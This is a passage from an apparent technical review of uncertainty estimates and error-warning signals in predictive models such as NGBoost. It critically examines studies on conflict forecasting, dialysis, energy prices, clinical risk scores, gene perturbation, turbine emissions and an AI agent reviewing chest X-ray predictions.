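In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) forecast the monthly number of deaths from armed conflict in 13,110 grid cells across Africa and the Middle East. Fewer than 0.4% of cells had any deaths in an average month of the training data, so the team split the problem in two. A classifier estimates the probability $p$ of any deaths, and a second model, trained only on cases with deaths, predicts how many there would be. For this second task, an automatic search chose NGBoost over two kinds of random forest in 75% of the models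 for the whole area and 80% of the regional ones. Each forecast is a sample of 1,000 possible outcomes, of which a share $p$ comes from the second model and the rest are zeros.

The forecasts beat simple benchmarks in almost every comparison and came first for grid cells in a public forecasting competition. In 2018, for example, their average CRPS was 0.130, compared with 0.144 for always predicting zero deaths. But Mittermaier and colleagues scored whole distributions and did not test whether forecasts with a wider predicted spread tended to have larger errors.

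The variance would probably be a poor flag here. If the number of deaths in a violent month has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the variance of the whole forecast is

$$p\,s^2 + p(1-p)\,m^2.$$

The table shows the result for $m = 20$ and $s = 30$.

| Probability of any deaths | Expected deaths | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 1 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 23.5 |

Variance is mostly high where the model already predicts violence, so it adds little to the predicted risk. The worst surprises happen where the variance is low. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the sampled outcomes were zero, yet a significant number of people died. A variance threshold would have classed this forecast as one of the safest. Variance is therefore the wrong quantity to threshold when the most serious error is missing an unexpected outbreak. One such miss doesn't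 prove that the predicted probability was wrong, because events with a probability below 1% do sometimes happen.

Mittermaier and colleagues suggest rejecting forecasts that are too uncertain and detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they leave both to future work.

### Dialysis, electricity and suspected heart attacks

Li and colleagues added NGBoost and quantile boosting to their dialysis study because the journal's editor had asked for uncertainty estimates. They measured how many outcomes the prediction intervals covered and how wide the intervals were, but not whether predictions were less accurate for patients with wider intervals.

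They preferred NGBoost because its 80% intervals were narrower, averaging 0.49 in the internal validation set against 0.61 for quantile boosting, which they considered too cautious. This comparison may be unfair, because they describe fitting the 5% and 95% quantiles, which enclose a 90% interval. If these are the intervals they scored, quantile boosting's coverage of 86.8% was slightly below its target, so its intervals weren't too cautious. A Normal 90% interval is 1.28 times as wide as an 80% one, so at the same level NGBoost's intervals would have averaged about 0.63, no narrower than quantile boosting's.

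Their software for clinicians shows the average prediction of three other models, along with NGBoost's median and interval. The interval would need to be tested separately as a guide to the three-model average's errors. They also removed patients with extreme outcomes from the training data. This may make the predicted spread too small for unusual patients, whose predictions most need a warning.

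*Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting for Mountainous Wind Farms* (2026) connects the two models more closely. A neural network predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of a wind farm's output. NGBoost takes these quantiles as inputs and predicts a mean and a standard deviation, with a separate model for each forecast horizon. NGBoost can then learn when the network's quantiles tend to be too close together. But it needs to be trained on quantiles for cases the network has not trained on. Otherwise the network will look more accurate than it is, and NGBoost's spread will be too small.

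*Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* fits one NGBoost model for each of two states of the electricity system and combines them in a mixture. Suppose the two states are equally likely, with predicted prices of 50 and 90 and a standard deviation of 10 in each. By the law of total variance, the combined variance is $100+400=500$, a standard deviation of about 22. A threshold on the combined standard deviation can therefore flag periods when the state is hard to predict, a risk that neither model shows alone. The alternative methods in the study use a fixed standard deviation for each state.

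*Selective classification with machine learning uncertainty estimates improves ACS prediction* (2024) used an ensemble of boosted trees to predict whether patients outside hospital had acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. It measured uncertainty as the entropy of the ensemble's average probability and withheld predictions for patients whose entropy was too high for automatic classification.

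This result is for classification, so it provides little evidence about predicted variance in regression. With only two possible outcomes, the entropy depends entirely on the average probability and is highest at 50%. Three models that predict 10%, 50% and 90% have the same entropy as three that all predict 50%. Withholding the patients with the highest entropy therefore means withholding those whose average probability is closest to 50%. In regression, the mean does not determine the variance, so the variance can add information that the prediction lacks.

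### Distance to the training data and disagreement with another model

Predicted variance is one of several possible warning signals. Another is the distance between a new case and the training data, which can be measured without knowing any outcomes. A second model can also check the first. The comparisons below come from a neural network and clinical risk scores, not from boosted trees.

Gao (2026), in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, studied predictions of how cells respond when researchers alter two genes at once. The models' training data included the effect of altering each gene alone but not the pair together. A simple alternative prediction is the sum of the two known single-gene effects. Gao's warning signal, additive disagreement, is the gap between a model's prediction and this sum.

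The table shows how well several signals worked for GEARS, a neural network designed for this task, in 75 evaluations.

| Signal | Rank correlation with error | Error reduction, 10% withheld | Error reduction, 50% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive disagreement | 0.98 | 12% | 38% |
| Size of the predicted effect | 0.98 | 11% | 38% |
| Variance between ensemble members | 0.35 | 1% | 17% |
| Distance to nearest training cases | 0.29 | 4% | 16% |
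| Mahalanobis distance | −0.08 | 2% | −7% |
| Random order | 0.07 | −2% | 6% |

Distance did badly because both genes had been seen before and only their combination was new. The ensemble variance misses errors that all the members share. Unlike NGBoost's variance, it also leaves out noise in the outcome, so these results don't show that a boosted model's variance would do equally badly.

A correlation of 0.98 is far above what even perfect variances usually achieve, because the sum of the single-gene effects was closer to the truth than GEARS in all 75 evaluations. The distance between GEARS and the sum was therefore nearly the same as GEARS's error. For one pair of genes, the sum had an error of 0.036 and GEARS differed from it by 0.087, so GEARS's error had to be at least 0.051. It was 0.096.

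But if the simple method is always better, it makes sense to use it instead of GEARS. Replacing GEARS with the sum reduces the average error from 0.0336 to 0.0142, or by 58%, without withholding any predictions. Withholding half of GEARS's predictions reduces it by only 38%. Disagreement is more useful as a warning when neither model is clearly better. Its usefulness also depends on how error is measured. When Gao counted only the 20 most relevant genes for each pair, additive disagreement's score for detecting the worst predictions fell from 0.99 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

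*Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* (Myers, Ng and colleagues, 2020) also found disagreement more useful than closeness to training cases. The study examined the GRACE score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of death within six months of acute coronary syndrome, using data from more than 40,000 patients. Its warning signal compares the score with another risk estimate derived from the same training data. In the 1% of patients with the strongest warnings, the GRACE score had significantly larger errors and was worse at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived.

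They compared this with a "trust score" based on whether a patient's nearest neighbours in the training data had the predicted outcome. The least trusted 1% of patients had about the same average error as everyone else, and for a model that predicts strokes, their errors were significantly smaller. Disagreement also did less well on strokes, where the patients it marked had larger errors but the difference was not statistically significant.

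Myers and colleagues' method needs only summary statistics of the training data, so a hospital that can't get the patient records behind a risk score can still use it. A user of a boosted dosing model could run a similar check by comparing its predictions with those of an established dosing formula, although neither study tested this.

### Training a model to predict the error

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors on held-out cases. NGBoost's trees for $\log\sigma$ do something similar, but they learn from training residuals, which can be smaller than the errors on new cases. The second model can also use inputs that the original predictor lacks, such as the distance to the training data.

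Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, built such a system for nitrogen oxide emissions. They had operating data from 57 gas turbines but emissions measurements from only one. Their predictor is an ensemble of neural networks that output a mean, a standard deviation and a separate confidence value. During training, the target for this confidence is

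$$c = e^{-\text{error}/5},$$

so an exact prediction should get a confidence of 1, and one that is off by 5 units should get 0.37.

On the turbine with measurements, the average absolute error was 0.202 for all predictions, 0.170 for the most confident 90%, 0.117 for the most confident half and 0.070 for the most confident tenth. This is a proper retention test with a clear result, but it evaluated a neural network's learned confidence and did not cover boosted trees or predicted variance.

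A boosting model, XGBoost, then predicts the absolute error from the confidence, the predicted spread, the disagreement between the networks and the Mahalanobis distance. Potts and colleagues convert its output to a trust score from 0 to 100 and three trust levels.

| Trust level | Predictions, measured turbine | Average error, measured turbine | Predictions, other turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 111,652 |
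| Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 128,825 |
| Low | 4 | 1.11 | 9,346 |

The errors increase as trust falls, but the medium and low levels contain only 72 measured predictions. Withholding those 72 predictions would lower the average error by about 3%. On the other turbines, more than half of the predictions have medium or low trust. Lower trust seems reasonable for unfamiliar machines, but nobody knows how large the errors are on those turbines. Like other tree models, the XGBoost model can't extrapolate to signals beyond those of the measured turbine.

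Potts and colleagues argue that no single signal is enough. On the other turbines, the average Mahalanobis distance was slightly lower for low-trust predictions (5.95) than for high-trust ones (6.07), so distance and trust measure different things. The paper reports no retention curve for the combined score, however, so the results don't show whether it ranks errors better than the confidence value alone.

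Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, did make that kind of comparison, again without boosting. They predict AI models' scores on benchmarks the models haven't been tested on, using 2,604 known scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The predictor fits a simple pattern with two underlying factors to these scores. Half of its held-out predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual score.

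They then trained three error models, each either a linear regression or a small neural network. One used only the disagreement among several predictors. Another used the amount and quality of the supporting data, such as how many scores were known for the AI model and whether a similar benchmark existed. The third, a hybrid, used both. They trained each error model on some held-out predictions and tested it on others, so its training data did not include the errors it had to rank.

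The hybrid ranked the errors best. The median error fell from 3.10 points for the most trusted 60% of predictions to 2.51 for the most trusted 40% and 1.83 for the most trusted 20%. This is good evidence that disagreement and data support contain different information. However, the median can be small even if a few trusted predictions are badly wrong, so a small median isn't enough where a single large error is dangerous.

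The same approach would be easy to try with NGBoost. An error model could take the predicted variance, the disagreement within an ensemble and the distance to the training data as inputs. One reason to include distance is that, in the wine experiment, a simple distance recognised red wines better than the boosted ensembles did. But the error model needs held-out cases that resemble those it will be used on. If the held-out cases all come from one hospital or one turbine, the model can't learn how much the error grows elsewhere.

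### A yes-or-no flag or the raw numbers

An accurate warning helps only if the recipient acts on it. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, tested how the form of a warning affects an AI agent. The predictor was a neural network that looked for eight findings in chest X-rays. To measure uncertainty, they repeated each prediction 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and took the standard deviation. The agent, based on the language model GPT-5.1, had to accept each result or order a further check, such as a second reading by a radiologist.

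They drew 500 cases and gave the agent four versions of each. Each version contained either the prediction alone or the prediction with its uncertainty, presented either as raw numbers or as a flag that marked each finding as "elevated risk" or "normal". A small statistical model produced the flags from the same numbers. The raw version with uncertainty also included the typical range of the standard deviation for each finding, for comparison. The table shows the results with uncertainty included. "Uncertain findings" are those with above-median uncertainty.

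| | Raw numbers | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the network's errors that the agent caught | 63% | 79% |
| Uncertain findings sent for a further check | 66% | 84% |
| Uncertain findings where the agent accepted a wrong result | 8.5% | 2.7% |

Even without the uncertainty, the flag raised the share of errors caught by 11 percentage points. Adding the uncertainty to the prediction improved error detection only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For this agent, the form of the warning probably mattered at least as much as the extra information in it.

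Greater caution explains only part of the improvement. An agent that accepts fewer findings will also accept fewer wrong ones, but a smaller share of the findings it accepted were wrong, too. With raw numbers, the agent accepted 34% of the uncertain findings, and about a quarter of those were wrong (8.5 out of 34). With the flag, it accepted 16%, and about a sixth of those were wrong (2.7 out of 16).

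The agent with the flag caught about the same share of errors as a fixed rule that sends every flagged finding for a check would have, so the agent's own judgement seems to have added little to error detection. A newer language model might make better use of the raw numbers.

A flag also reflects a judgment, hidden from its user, about how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Hauke and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises the share of errors caught plus the share of correct results passed. If 10% of results are wrong, that threshold is best only if missing an error is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that weighs the two differently would need a different threshold, and an agent that simply follows the flag can't correct for this.

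The experiment involved classification and no human clinicians. Hauke and colleagues cite a 2022 systematic review that concluded that the benefits of uncertainty estimates for clinicians working with AI were still largely uninvestigated. Doctors may well respond differently from the agent, which judged each case separately and could not learn from earlier false alarms. Even with perfect variances, about two-thirds of the flags in the earlier example were false alarms, and a doctor who notices this may start to ignore the flags.

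Explaining why a prediction was flagged might help people decide which flags to take seriously. Potts and colleagues' system attaches a short report to each prediction. One example report has a trust score of 65 and lists moderate disagreement between the networks, moderate predicted uncertainty and low confidence as the causes. Potts and colleagues did not test whether operators make better decisions with these reports.

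In regression, a flag also leaves out information the reviewer needs. It can prompt a doctor to check a warfarin dose, but it doesn't show whether the plausible doses lie between 25 and 40 mg or between 7 and 56 mg. A dosing system could use the flag to select patients for review and then show the doctor the interval, provided someone has checked the interval's calibration for patients with high predicted variance.
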